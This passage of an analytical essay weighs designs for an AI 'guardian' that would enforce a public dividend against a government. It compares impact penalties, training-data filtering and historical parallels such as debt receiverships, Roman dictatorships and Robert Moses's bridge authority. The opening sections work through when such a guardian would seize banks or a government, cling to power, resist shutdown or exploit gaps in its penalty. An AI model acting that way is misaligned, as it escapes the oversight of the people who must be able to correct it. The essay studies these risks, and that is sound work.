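The other goals can be arbitrary, such as acquiring copper or occupying a certain building. An action that gives the agent general power makes many of these goals easier to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty even if nobody thought to forbid it. The vertical lines denote absolute value, so losses of ability count as well as gains. The designers choose λ, the penalty for each unit of change.

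Suppose a guardian's abilities are measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Making the usual payment changes them by 1 point on average, taking over a bank by 20, and taking over the whole government by 90. In the earlier example, a failed payment cost $1 trillion, and the first expansion, taking over a bank, reduced the expected loss by $5 billion. If each point of change costs the guardian $300 million, it makes the payment, which costs it only that amount. It doesn't take over the bank, because that would cost $6 billion and reduce the expected loss by only $5 billion.

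If the government then refused to pay, the guardian would compare a loss of $1 trillion with a charge of $27 billion for taking over the government. It would act, so this design could in principle hold back in ordinary years and still fight when the payment was in danger. The price affects how soon it would fight:

| Price per point | Charge for taking over the government | Chance of default at which takeover becomes worthwhile |
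|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $27 billion | 2.7% |
| $5 billion | $450 billion | 45% |
| $10 billion | $900 billion | 90% |
| $12 billion | $1,080 billion | never |

At the lowest of these prices, the guardian would overthrow a government it thought had a 3 per cent chance of defaulting, if it had no cheaper way to remove the risk. At the highest, it would let the payment fail. The prices in between look more sensible, but these figures assume that the guardian always wins and that the designers know in advance how much a default would cost. If the government could make the payment seem less valuable to the guardian, or a takeover more expensive, it could default without resistance.

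The penalty could also keep the guardian in power after an emergency. Once it controlled the government, giving up that control would be another change of 90 points compared with doing nothing, and would incur the penalty again. The designers could instead measure every change against the guardian's abilities on the day they launched it. But those abilities would change as the economy grew, even if the guardian did nothing, and it might then try to undo the growth to avoid the penalty.

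Shutdown is also a problem. If the guardian would lose all its abilities by doing nothing while the government switched it off, staying on would count as a large gain and be penalized. That penalty is useful in most AI systems because it makes them less inclined to resist their operators, but in a guardian it makes it easier for the government to default.

The measure also has gaps. It covers only the guardian's own abilities, so the guardian might face very little penalty if a second AI system took over the banks on its behalf. The list of other goals could also omit something important, such as influence over judges. A guardian under pressure from a government would have a strong reason to look for gaps like these.

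### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also try to keep an AI system ignorant of dangerous subjects by removing material about them from its training data. This is a capability limit in the strict sense, and it has more experimental evidence than the other designs.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models that lacked knowledge that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In the other, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used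 less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Several hundred steps of retraining or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). But when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Another method, which scrambles a model's internal handling of a dangerous subject, prevented this. No defence they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

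Filtering can remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, and it may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. With filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times more computing to learn medicine, and the effect grew with model size.

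The Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a leading model in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and modify it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company wanted to avoid releasing a model that would push the limits of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

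| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Earlier Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but most of its new hacking ability remained. It still improved on its predecessor by almost 48 percentage points, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cuts.

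Two features of the model may explain why the effect was so small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more training, so the cuts may have come too late to remove what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models on filtered data from the beginning. Hacking also depends heavily on skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot deliberately kept and improved. A very good programmer can find many software flaws without reading about attacks, whereas a model cannot easily work out the details of a particular virus from general biology.

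Most of the abilities designers might want to remove from a guardian, such as bargaining, planning and persuasion, are more like hacking than like knowledge of viruses, because they draw on general intelligence. A guardian needs that intelligence to recognise a disguised repeal. If it can read budgets and work out which new tax would cancel the dividend, it can probably also work out which minister to threaten. Filtering might still keep it from learning to build particular weapons, which would at least limit the means available to it.

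Successful filtering would also help the government. A guardian with no knowledge of cyberattacks would have to defend its payment network against a state that employed hackers, and it could learn from their attacks only as they happened. Its designers could assign defence to a separate system, but that system would need the knowledge they had removed from the guardian, and the guardian might come to control it.

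### Supplying the missing ability in an emergency

Filtered models can use dangerous text when somebody supplies it, so designers could perhaps keep a guardian weak in ordinary years and make it strong during a default. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. A guardian's designers could likewise lock away cyberattack methods and the passwords to powerful equipment, and let several independent bodies unlock them if they agreed that the government had defaulted.

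This would remove much of the guardian's discretion in ordinary years, because it could not threaten anything that required knowledge it lacked. But the discretion would pass to the people with the keys, who could sell it, as could a panel that grants exceptions to an automatic penalty. A government planning a default would only need to bribe, arrest or replace enough of them to prevent agreement.

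Taking back what the guardian had read in the library would be easier, in one respect, than taking back ordinary knowledge. A model does not permanently store a text it has read unless it is retrained on it. The designers could therefore erase what the guardian had read by restarting it from a clean copy, which Finnveden and colleagues recommend for preventing drift. However, the guardian would still control any banks and networks it had seized before the restart.

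## Foreign control of state revenue to secure debt payments

Between about 1870 and the Second World War, foreign officials took over some of the revenue of more than a dozen states, often after a default and usually to make sure that creditors were paid. Historians call such an arrangement a receivership, or international financial control. No AI system has yet enforced a payment against a government. Receiverships are the closest historical case of a guardian for one payment, because the officials had a written task, received the money before the government could spend it, and had the backing of powerful states.

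Receivers met hostility because they took money from taxpayers and sent it to foreign bondholders. A guardian of a dividend would pay the citizens themselves, so it might avoid that hostility. But a permanent dividend needs a permanent guardian, while a country can send receivers home once it has paid off its debt.

### Four controls in the Middle East and the Balkans

*Sovereign Debt and International Financial Control* (Tunçer, 2015) compares four of these arrangements, in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Serbia and Greece. All four followed a default and gave bondholders first call on certain revenues, but they ended very differently.

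Egypt's ruler, the Khedive Ismail, had borrowed heavily in London and Paris, and in April 1876 his government suspended payment on its treasury bonds. Tunçer describes what followed in a chapter of Pénet and Flores Zendejas's *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies* (2021). In May a new debt office, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, gained the right to customs duties, the taxes on salt and tobacco, and the taxes of Cairo, Alexandria and several provinces. Foreign governments nominated its commissioners. Egypt promised not to change these taxes or borrow again without the commissioners' consent.

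Many bondholders thought this was too little. In November 1876 a second settlement placed the railways and the port of Alexandria under a commission of two Englishmen, a Frenchman and two Egyptians. It also created two controllers-general, one British and one French, to oversee the government's receipts and accounts. Any single debt commissioner could now sue the government in the mixed courts, which heard foreigners' claims against the Egyptian state.

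A very bad harvest and a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire then made Egypt's finances worse. In 1878 a commission of inquiry blamed the country's financial trouble on arbitrary taxation, the lack of a proper budget, the unequal distribution of land and water, and forced labour on the Khedive's estates. Nobody could remove those causes without governing the country. The foreign commissioners' task had been to receive some taxes and pay some bondholders, but only about two years later the Khedive had to accept a cabinet in which a Briton headed the finance ministry and a Frenchman headed public works.

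Order broke down in Egypt, and Britain occupied the country in 1882. British officials then ran its finances until the First World War, and paying the bondholders became one of their many tasks. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) reports that the officials limited the Egyptian assembly's power to authorise spending and cut the debt from ten times yearly tax revenue to five in about a decade. The railway network quadrupled.

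Tunisia's history was similar. After it defaulted in 1867, French, British and Italian representatives joined a financial commission there. France made the country a protectorate in 1881 and guaranteed its debt, which left the commission with nothing to do. Tunçer argues that rivalry among the creditors' governments at first kept any one of them from dominating either country. But the commissions had no good way to settle conflicts between the creditors, which helped bring about direct rule by the strongest power. Designers who want several independent bodies to share control of a guardian would face the same problem, since rivalry could keep any one body from dominating, but unsettled conflicts could help the strongest take over.

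The Ottoman Empire defaulted at about the same time as Egypt, and in 1881 it agreed to a Public Debt Administration under a council of bondholders' representatives. The administration collected taxes directly and employed thousands of people. It later handled revenues that backed the government's guarantees to railway builders. By 1914 the government expected to cede about 14 million of its 28 million liras of yearly revenue to the administration, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017).

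Even so, the Ottoman government never lost its political sovereignty to foreign powers. In *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation* (2015), Tunçer argues that the administration had wide influence over taxes and money partly because the government chose to cooperate with its creditors. In *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)*, Şen describes the administration as a semi-autonomous part of the Ottoman state and rejects the view that it was an outside organisation completely controlled by the bondholders.

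When war broke out in 1914, the administration's British and French members calculated that the empire would stay out if it could not pay its army, so the administration tried to keep the government from seizing its revenues. It was now using a right to collect taxes for bondholders to influence a decision about war. The attempt failed. The government suspended debt payments in August and entered the war in November. In March 1915 the administration, which knew that the government was considering seizing its revenues, agreed to help issue paper money. The seven issues that followed, worth about 160 million liras, helped to finance the war.

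Serbia and Greece came under foreign financial control in the 1890s, on terms that left their governments more freedom. Serbia's creditors relied on an Autonomous Monopoly Administration, which drew on income from state monopolies. Tunçer's *Control, Reform and Political Competition* (2015) presents it as a step from direct control towards less intrusive supervision. Greece accepted an international commission in 1898, after losing a war to the Ottoman Empire, because it had to pay an indemnity as well as its old debts. The commission did not keep Greece from fighting again. According to figures cited by Mitchener and Weidenmier, Greece spent 194 million drachmas on its military between 1905 and 1911 and another 411 million on wars in the Balkans. The wars of this period, paid for partly with foreign loans, enlarged Greece's territory by 68 per cent.

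| Debtor | What foreign officials controlled | How far their role grew | Political sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, from 1876 | Customs, salt and tobacco taxes, taxes of several provinces and cities, then railways and a port | To two ministries by 1878, then to all public finance under British occupation | Lost in 1882 |
| Ottoman Empire, from 1881 | Many taxes and the salt monopoly, about half of state revenue by 1914 | To railway finance and, during the war, paper money | Kept |
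| Serbia, from 1895 | Income from state monopolies | Remained closer to supervision than to direct control | Kept |
| Greece, from 1898 | Revenues set aside for old debts and a war indemnity | Oversight of finances, without control of war and peace | Kept |

Three of the four debtors kept their political sovereignty, so control over revenue does not inevitably become control over everything. The written terms alone do not explain why Egypt lost its sovereignty. The Ottoman debt administration collected taxes for more than thirty years before the First World War without an occupation, while Egypt went from a debt office to British rule in six years. Tunçer (2015), in *Resistance vs Cooperation*, looks for the explanation in each country's political and fiscal institutions, and in whether its government resisted its creditors or worked with them. A guardian of a dividend would usually face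 resistance, because its purpose is to enforce payment when the government has decided to stop paying.

### What the bondholders gained

Mitchener and Weidenmier tested whether military pressure or foreign control of a state's finances, imposed in response to a default, made repayment more likely. They call these responses "supersanctions". They count 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913, and 12 of the defaults led to supersanctions.

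Their main measure is the chance of default that investors seemed to expect when they bought a new bond. Investors could always buy safe British government bonds, so a riskier borrower had to offer a higher yield. If R is the yield on the new bond, B is the British yield, and a default would wipe out the whole loan, an investor breaks even when the chance of default is:

p = (R − B) ÷ (R + 100)

With a British yield of 3 per cent, for example, a country that has to offer 8 per cent has an implied default risk of 4.6 per cent. If it can borrow at 5 per cent, the risk is 1.9 per cent.

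Mitchener and Weidenmier found bond issue prices from both before and after a supersanction for five countries. The average implied risk fell from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent, a drop of more than 60 per cent. Nearly half of the earlier bonds were Ottoman, and the drop is about 56 per cent if each country counts equally. The risk rose slightly in Nicaragua.

Prices of existing bonds show a similar pattern for seven countries. The spread, which is the extra yield over British bonds, fell by about 8 percentage points. Spreads were falling elsewhere too, so Mitchener and Weidenmier subtracted the spread of Chile, a reliable payer, which still left a fall of more than 7 points. The countries in their sample were in default for 47 per cent of the period before a supersanction and almost none of the period afterwards.

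This is fairly strong evidence that creditors became safer, but weaker evidence of why. Governments tended to intervene where they had strategic or military interests, so the 12 cases were not a random selection. Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that they cannot observe what the debtors would have done if left alone, but they think reform was unlikely without foreign pressure, since most of these countries had defaulted repeatedly.

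Implied default risk fell by 86 per cent in Egypt, which lost its independence, but it also fell by 66 per cent in the Ottoman Empire and 64 per cent in Greece, which did not. There are too few countries to rely on the exact figures, but they suggest that creditors could get most of the extra security without anyone taking over the government.

Creditors gained less from holding assets than from controlling revenue. In six other cases they accepted railways or land in settlement of a default. Peru, for instance, handed over its state railways for 66 years, along with guano, public land and some steamboats. Three of the six countries defaulted again within a decade, and none went on to sell large amounts of new debt in London. A railway could give creditors an income but little say over the country's next loan or budget, whereas foreign officials who collected the customs every day could prevent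 a default.

### The Dominican Republic, 1905–1941

The United States set up its own receiverships in Latin America, and the first, in the Dominican Republic, shows most clearly how the powers used for a narrow task can expand. In 1904 the country was in its fifth year of civil war. American owners of sugar plantations and railways feared for their property, and American agents captured a letter in which a rebel general asked the German consul for military aid. According to Arroyo and Maurer's *Fiscal Receiverships and Charter Cities* (2013), the Dominican president, Carlos Morales, had to plead with a reluctant US government before it would take over his customs houses.

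The US and Dominican governments agreed in January 1905 that American officials would run the Dominican customs service and report to the Dominican president. The officials would spend up to 55 per cent of the revenue on the debt and pass the rest to the Dominican government. That government would need American approval to change its tariffs or issue new debt. The US Senate rejected the agreement. The Dominican finance minister then suggested going ahead without a treaty, and at the end of March a retired American colonel, George Colton, took charge of the customs service.

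Colton's staff found nobody patrolling the 150-mile border with Haiti, so anyone could bring in goods there without paying duty. They recruited a mounted frontier guard of 118 armed Dominicans under five American commanders. An enlisted man earned $300 a year, about three times a Dominican soldier's pay. The guards also delivered the post near the border. For the coast, the Americans bought four patrol boats and armed each with a rapid-fire gun. Two Americans died in a fight with smugglers. The guard and the boats helped to collect customs duties, and they also gave the customs office a small armed force on land and at sea.

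Revenue rose, though better administration may have contributed little. Rebels had often seized customs houses to pay for their campaigns, and most of these attacks stopped once American officials worked in the customs houses and American gunboats patrolled nearby. Arroyo and Maurer compare the Americans' role to that of a modern United Nations peacekeeping mission. The American presence protected the revenue but did not bring peace, because the rebels found other money in the countryside.

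Rebels killed the Dominican president in 1911, and the country slid back into civil war. In 1916, when the state seemed close to collapse, President Woodrow Wilson's administration took formal control of it. The occupation was unpopular with American voters. The United States returned the government to Dominicans in 1922, and the last marines left in 1924. American officials kept control of the country's fiscal institutions until 1941 (Abad and Maurer 2021, *When Interventions Fail*). The receivership had begun 11 years before the occupation and continued for 17 years after it.

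### Receivers who could not collect

The Dominican increase in revenue was the exception. Arroyo and Maurer studied eight American receiverships in Latin America and found that revenue generally fell when foreign officials took over. Abad and Maurer, a later paper by the same two economists, covers several kinds of American intervention between 1900 and 1929, including those that used only troops. Customs revenue per person fell by about 17 per cent in the first year of an intervention. The estimates suggest that it fell further if the Americans stayed, but this further fall is statistically uncertain.

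A collapse in revenue might have caused an intervention instead of resulting from it. To allow for this, Abad and Maurer used each country's sailing distance to Hamburg to predict interventions, because the United States was more likely to intervene where it feared German influence. The Panama Canal, which was built for reasons unrelated to these countries' tax revenue, shortened that distance for Pacific ports. This method produced a larger estimated fall in revenue. It assumes that the canal did not reduce customs revenue in some other way, which is plausible, since easier shipping would normally increase trade. While the Americans stayed, coup attempts became less likely, by about 3 percentage points a year, but wars did not.

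The receivers' experiences help explain the poor results. In 1921 Peru's president asked the United States to choose someone to run the customs service, and Washington nominated William Cumberland, an economics professor from Minnesota. Clerks he dismissed stayed at their desks and lived on bribes, and one corrupt official challenged him to a duel. He discovered that members of congress were taking a quarter of schoolteachers' pay when they cashed the teachers' vouchers, and they offered him a share. He left in 1924. His contract had given him wide authority over customs, but few people in Peru were willing to carry out his orders.

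Panama's government repeatedly evaded the control of its American fiscal agent. In 1919 President Belisario Porras borrowed $150,000 from the United Fruit Company against the tax on banana exports. He then obtained a law that let the treasury pay cabinet members' drafts without the agent's approval. When American diplomats protested, he declared the agent's office unconstitutional. American pressure soon forced him to retract this, but officials kept evading the agent, who resigned in 1922. The next agent let the government spend as it wished, including on expensive cars for the president, the cabinet and the agent himself.

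Control of the whole state did not increase customs revenue in Cuba either. An American governor, Charles Magoon, ran the country from 1906 to 1909. He feared a return to violence, so he kept the peace among the political factions by giving their supporters government jobs, much as Cuban presidents had done.

Creditors can become safer even while a state collects less, so these findings do not necessarily conflict with those of Mitchener and Weidenmier. Suppose a government collects $100 million in customs and pays $20 million to its creditors. If receivers take over and revenue falls by 17 per cent while the creditors' share rises to 55 per cent, the creditors get about $46 million and the government keeps about $37 million instead of $80 million. The two studies also cover different cases. Mitchener and Weidenmier stop in 1913, and most of the new bonds they examine came from countries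 under European control. A guardian could similarly keep a dividend safe while weakening the rest of the state, which would hurt the citizens who receive the dividend.

### Whether the office expanded or its backers did

Abad and Maurer think the United States intervened to keep Germany out of the region, not to collect debts. They note that Washington often accompanied intervention with debt forgiveness. On at least three occasions it encouraged the governments it controlled to default. Mitchener and Weidenmier give debt a larger role. They describe President Theodore Roosevelt's policy as partly a promise to protect European investors, though they agree that he also wanted to assert American dominance and keep European forces away. Abad and Maurer's account of the motive is more convincing for the American cases, because it is hard to explain why Washington would encourage default if it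 put creditors first.

If they are right, the Dominican occupation was an expansion of power by the American government that backed the customs receivership. The receivers armed themselves to collect duties, but Wilson's government took over the state. In Haiti, American marines left in 1934, while American officials went on running the revenue services until 1947. In both countries, the receivership could be separated from the wider power that had accompanied it.

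Egypt is harder to classify. The foreign commissioners' role grew between 1876 and 1878, before any occupation, because the causes of the missed payments lay outside the taxes they controlled. The British government made the later decision to occupy, and it also cared about the Suez Canal. Bond prices suggest that investors relied more on the great powers than on the debt office, the Caisse. Egyptian yields in London did not recover immediately when the Caisse opened. But Egyptian and Tunisian spreads fell considerably after the Congress of Berlin in 1878 recognised Britain's acquisition of Cyprus and left France free to dominate Tunisia. Tunçer takes this as a sign that bondholders expected the new division of influence to settle the debts.

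The Ottoman administration expanded in another way, largely by agreement with the government it supervised. It had tax collectors across the empire and the confidence of foreign lenders, so it was useful for railway finance and later for issuing money, neither of which required an army. A competent institution that protected a dividend might grow for the same reason, if governments kept asking it to take on more work because it was the only one everybody trusted.

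Most receivers had little force of their own. In the earlier models' terms, the slack belonged to the American, British and French governments, whose navies could threaten a debtor over any matter. This limited what receivers could do for themselves, but it also meant they were protected only while a foreign government remained willing to protect them. Ecuador appointed an American director of customs in the hope of winning diplomatic recognition, which the United States granted in 1928. A new Ecuadorian constitution removed the director's authority the following year, and he stayed on as an adviser. Arroyo and Maurer observe that debtors could easily end a receivership because the marines did not stand ready to restore it.

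An AI guardian that relied on a foreign state's forces would likewise depend on that state's continuing interest, and it would give that state a reason to be present in the country. An AI guardian with its own army would avoid this dependence. But it would also hold both the customs officer's job and control of the gunboats, so it could expand its power without a decision by anyone else.

### Tax stamps sold in New York

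Honduras secured a loan in 1926 through a simpler arrangement, which did not require foreigners to run its customs houses or patrol its borders. Under the contract, it placed a 3 per cent tax on exports and reserved the proceeds for the loan. Exporters paid by buying special stamps, which only the National City Bank of New York sold, so the bank received the money before the Honduran treasury could touch it. The US government agreed not to admit Honduran goods unless the exporter had paid the tax.

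Arroyo and Maurer use the stamps to show that a lender could secure a loan without a receivership. Mitchener and Weidenmier's list of defaults shows that Honduras resumed payment on its old debts in 1927, after 54 years in default. The timing suggests the stamps may have helped, but one case is not enough to establish how much they contributed.

Such a narrow device could work because the goods had to pass through American customs, which Honduras did not control. The United States was a major market for Honduran exports, and bananas spoil quickly, so exporters could not easily wait or ship them somewhere more distant. If the Honduran government had repealed the tax, its exporters would still have needed stamps to sell in the United States. American customs officers already inspected cargoes, and checking for payment required almost no judgement. They did not have to decide whether a new Honduran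 law was a disguised default, or investigate how Honduras spent the rest of its money.

The low rate also helped, because a 3 per cent tax gave exporters little reason to smuggle or look for other buyers and left the government free to run the rest of its budget. The device also created little new power. The United States could already close its market to Honduras for any reason, and the contract attached one small condition to that power. The bank could in principle have stopped exports by refusing to sell stamps, but this would have cut off the income that serviced the loan.

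A dividend would need a similar checkpoint, such as a foreign market that admitted a country's AI services only if the seller had paid into the dividend fund. The foreign government could still waive this condition in exchange for something else, and would have to remain willing to enforce it for as long as the dividend lasted. The sums would also be far larger. In a country that exports goods worth a fifth of its national income, a 3 per cent export tax raises 0.6 per cent of that income. A dividend worth a quarter of national income would need about forty times as much, which would give exporters and their own government strong reasons to avoid the checkpoint.

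## Offices and public bodies created for one purpose

A dividend too large for a device like the Honduran stamps to protect would need a guardian with much stronger powers. Its designers would rely on a written mandate to limit those powers to protecting the dividend. Alexander Hamilton argued in the 1780s that such limits are the wrong way to restrain a body with a vital task.

### Hamilton's case against limiting the means

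Hamilton wrote *The Federalist 23* (1787) to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US Constitution, which critics thought gave the federal government too much power. His premise was that whoever has to achieve an end must have the means. Nobody can foresee every danger to a country, so he concluded that the powers to raise armies, build fleets and pay for them for national defence "ought to exist without limitation". Under the existing arrangement, Congress could demand men and money from the states, which had a binding duty to supply them, but Hamilton thought experience had shown that a sense of duty was not enough. A guardian that could only bill the treasury would be in the same position as that Congress.

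*The Federalist 31* (1788) applies the argument to taxes. Opponents feared that the federal government would abolish state taxes on the pretext that they interfered with its own, until it controlled all revenue. Hamilton replied that anyone can imagine endless abuses of this kind, whatever limits a constitution sets. He argued that people who fear usurpation should look at how a government is composed and whom it depends on, and should not give it a task if they cannot trust it with the powers the task requires.

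Hamilton allowed one exception, for dangers that fall within fixed bounds. A dividend seems to qualify, because it is a known sum due on a known date to a known list of people. But a government can avoid paying it in any number of ways, including disguised repeals. His argument is therefore strong against a guarantee that is meant to cover every form of repeal using only a short list of permitted means. It has little force against a guarantee that covers one easily observed default, as the stamps did.

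Hamilton expected federal officials to behave because they depended on the people, who would "hold the scales in their own hands". This safeguard, which he preferred, would be weaker for a guardian, because a guarantee that has to survive elected governments removes much of that dependence. Hamilton also thought it inconsistent to make one body responsible for defence and give the effective powers to others. Rome had something close to this division for three centuries, with good results.

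### Roman dictators

Between 501 and 202 BC, the Roman Republic appointed about 70 men as dictator for some 85 terms, according to the historian Bret Devereaux's *The Roman Dictatorship* (2022). The Senate would advise the consuls, the two chief elected officials, to name a dictator for a stated task, or *causa*. The consul who made the choice could not choose himself. The task was usually a military campaign, but it could be to hold elections, put down sedition or perform a religious ceremony. A dictator had almost complete authority over his task until he finished it or six months had passed.

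Several Roman dictators read their mandates narrowly. In 494 BC Manius Valerius defeated a foreign enemy and urged the Senate to compromise with the discontented common people. When it refused, he said his powers could not settle the dispute and resigned. In 216 BC, after Hannibal's army had killed many senators at Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to enrol new ones. He said he had no authority to remove existing members.

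Lucius Manlius was appointed dictator of Rome to perform a religious rite, but he tried to use the office to fight a war. During a plague that Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* dates to 363 BC, older Romans recalled that a dictator had once ended a pestilence by hammering a nail into a temple wall, so the Senate had Manlius appointed to do it again. The Roman historian Livy writes in *Ab urbe condita* that Manlius preferred to think he had been appointed for political rather than religious reasons. He wanted to command in a war against the Hernici, a neighbouring people, and began conscripting an army. Citizens who failed to answer to their names faced fines, floggings and prison. The tribunes of the plebs, elected officials who protected ordinary citizens, unanimously opposed him, and he gave up the dictatorship, though Livy leaves open whether he did so freely or under compulsion. A tribune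 prosecuted him the following year.

Interpretation can also widen a mandate. In 314 BC, according to Attalus' *Maenius*, Gaius Maenius became dictator to investigate plots against Rome in the city of Capua. After the suspected ringleaders killed themselves and nothing remained to investigate there, he turned to Rome. In Livy's account, the decree came to cover anyone who had conspired against the republic, including candidates who made secret pacts to win office. Maenius insisted that his authority as a judge was unlimited, and the accused could not appeal to the tribunes. The nobles replied that he deserved to stand trial himself and would find this out when he left office. He resigned to face the charges, and the consuls' court acquitted him. Each expansion arguably fell within the wording of the decree, much as a guardian could arguably treat a school fee as a disguised cut in the dividend.

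None of the 85 dictatorships ended with the dictator seizing the state. Devereaux attributes this mainly to the limits on a dictator's power. The other officials stayed in post and could refuse to cooperate, the tribunes could obstruct him, and he could not make laws alone. His soldiers were citizens on short service, so to seize the state he would have had to persuade voters to abolish their own assemblies. He also had a reason to finish early, because Romans admired a man who gave up power sooner than he had to.

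This record is impressive, but it covers only takeovers, not smaller excesses such as those of Manlius and Maenius. A publisher's summary of Mark Wilson's book, *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries*, describes rigorous adherence to core principles, with rare deviations. Livy was writing some three centuries after these two episodes, so nobody can be sure how many others went unrecorded. No takeovers in 85 terms is also statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 3.5 per cent a term.

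Rome then appointed no dictators for well over a century. Lucius Cornelius Sulla took the title in 82 BC, just after capturing the city with an army that had served under him for years. The assembly that voted him the office knew that his soldiers were killing thousands of prisoners. His stated task was to reform the constitution, which could mean almost anything. He could make laws by decree, the tribunes could not stop him, and he had no time limit. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar, who had also marched on Rome before becoming dictator, used the same procedure from 49 BC and finally had himself made dictator for life. Devereaux calls their dictatorship a new office with an old name, and argues that the republic had already lost the conditions that made the earlier one safe.

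A permanent guardian with its own machines would resemble Sulla's dictatorship more than the early Roman dictatorship. It would have no fixed term and no soldiers who might go home. Its designers could make its powers lapse unless somebody renewed them every six months, but a government that wanted to end the dividend would decline to renew them.

### The Triborough Bridge Authority

New York created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge linking Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens. Such public authorities were supposed to sell bonds to build one thing, charge tolls until they had repaid the bonds, and then hand the bridge to the city and dissolve. The account of how this one came to exceed those limits comes mainly from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of its chairman, Robert Moses, and from a magazine excerpt reposted as *the power brokeriii* (2021).

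Moses also controlled the authority behind the Henry Hudson Bridge, between Manhattan and the Bronx. Both that bridge and the Triborough Bridge brought in more money than they needed. Bonds of $3.1 million for the Henry Hudson's lower level cost about $156,000 a year in interest and repayments, which 1.56 million drivers could cover at ten cents each. In 1938 more than 10.3 million drivers paid. The Triborough took in $2.9 million that year, against yearly debt costs of about $1.8 million. By law, the surplus had to go towards repaying the bonds early, so the more the bridges earned, the sooner Moses would lose control of them.

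If he could keep the surplus, he could borrow against it. His authorities' combined income of $4.5 million a year would support about $81 million of forty-year bonds at 4 per cent, $35 million more than they owed. Each additional dollar of yearly tolls could support roughly $18 more borrowing, and he could use some of that money to build new bridges with tolls of their own.

Moses drafted amendments to the Triborough law in 1937. Under the opening section, the authority would still exist only until it had paid its bonds in full. But a later section, apparently about something else, allowed it to replace its bonds with new ones at any time and to borrow for "any other corporate purpose". Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for the city's mayors, explained the effect to Caro. The authority could sell forty-year bonds, replace them in the thirty-ninth year, and never finish paying. This power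 also made a cap on its debt ineffective. An authority with a $53 million limit and $20 million in savings could pay off $20 million of debt and immediately borrow the same amount for another project.

The permitted purposes were broad too. The authority could build or widen any road "connecting" with the approaches to its bridges, and one of those approaches was six miles long. It could also create parks beside some of these roads and build any public facility consistent with the use of the project. Caro thought a determined chairman could use this wording to build almost anything in the city.

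A legislature can normally repeal powers it regrets granting. Moses prevented this by having the authority write its powers into the terms of its bonds. Those terms were a contract with the bondholders, and the US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. The state also promised holders of bonds issued after the start of 1940 that it would not allow a competing crossing, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

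Lenders had good reason to want such promises, because they were lending money for forty years and a later legislature might have won votes by abolishing the tolls. Recipients of a dividend would face the same commitment problem, which contracts solved for the lenders. But the contracts protected the authority's powers as well as the lenders' money. The bondholders were poor supervisors, since they had no reason to object to anything Moses did as long as their interest arrived on time. Citizens who received a full dividend every month might be equally indifferent to what else the guardian did.

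In 1938, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia learned how little control he had over the authority when he and Moses disagreed about its hiring. Moses threatened to raise the matter with the bondholders' lawyers. La Guardia wrote back that bondholders had no say in the administration of the city, and Moses advised him to read the contracts. La Guardia read them and dropped the subject. The contracts were only part of the reason. He also could not remove Moses from Triborough before the end of his term, three years later, without charges of wrongdoing. Moses was popular, and the mayor badly wanted the projects he was building.

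Caro's account has critics. In August 1974 Moses called it "full of mistakes" in a 23-page statement, which Boeing (2021) presents in *We Live in a Motorized Civilization*. City Journal argues that Moses lasted because he gave the city's politicians, business leaders and newspapers what they already wanted. A private planning group had proposed 2,548 miles of roads in 1929, before Moses had much influence, and elected officials approved the crossings he later built with surplus tolls. He still needed the city's Board of Estimate to let him acquire land. In 1953 it delayed a section of the Cross-Bronx Expressway that would displace about 1,400 families, and approved the plan the following year.

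These approvals show that Moses could not do as he liked, but they are weaker evidence that officials would have chosen the same projects without him. The city lacked the engineers to draw up alternatives and the money to build them, while Moses could offer finished plans and sometimes the funds, so a mayor who turned him down risked getting nothing. City Journal is probably right that New York's leaders wanted highways, but the authority's surplus gave Moses a large say in which ones they got and whether the money went to anything else.

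Triborough's independence ended in the 1960s, when the state wanted its tolls for public transport. The authority resisted sharing them, as The Village Voice's *New York’s Master Builders* recounts. *The Billionaire’s Ambitions* describes the 1967 proposal by Governor Nelson Rockefeller and his aide William Ronan to join Triborough to the city's transit system. The bondholders' contract was still the main legal obstacle. Their trustee, Chase Manhattan Bank, whose president was the governor's brother David, went to court and then settled with the state. Triborough became part of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority in 1968, and Moses lost his position.

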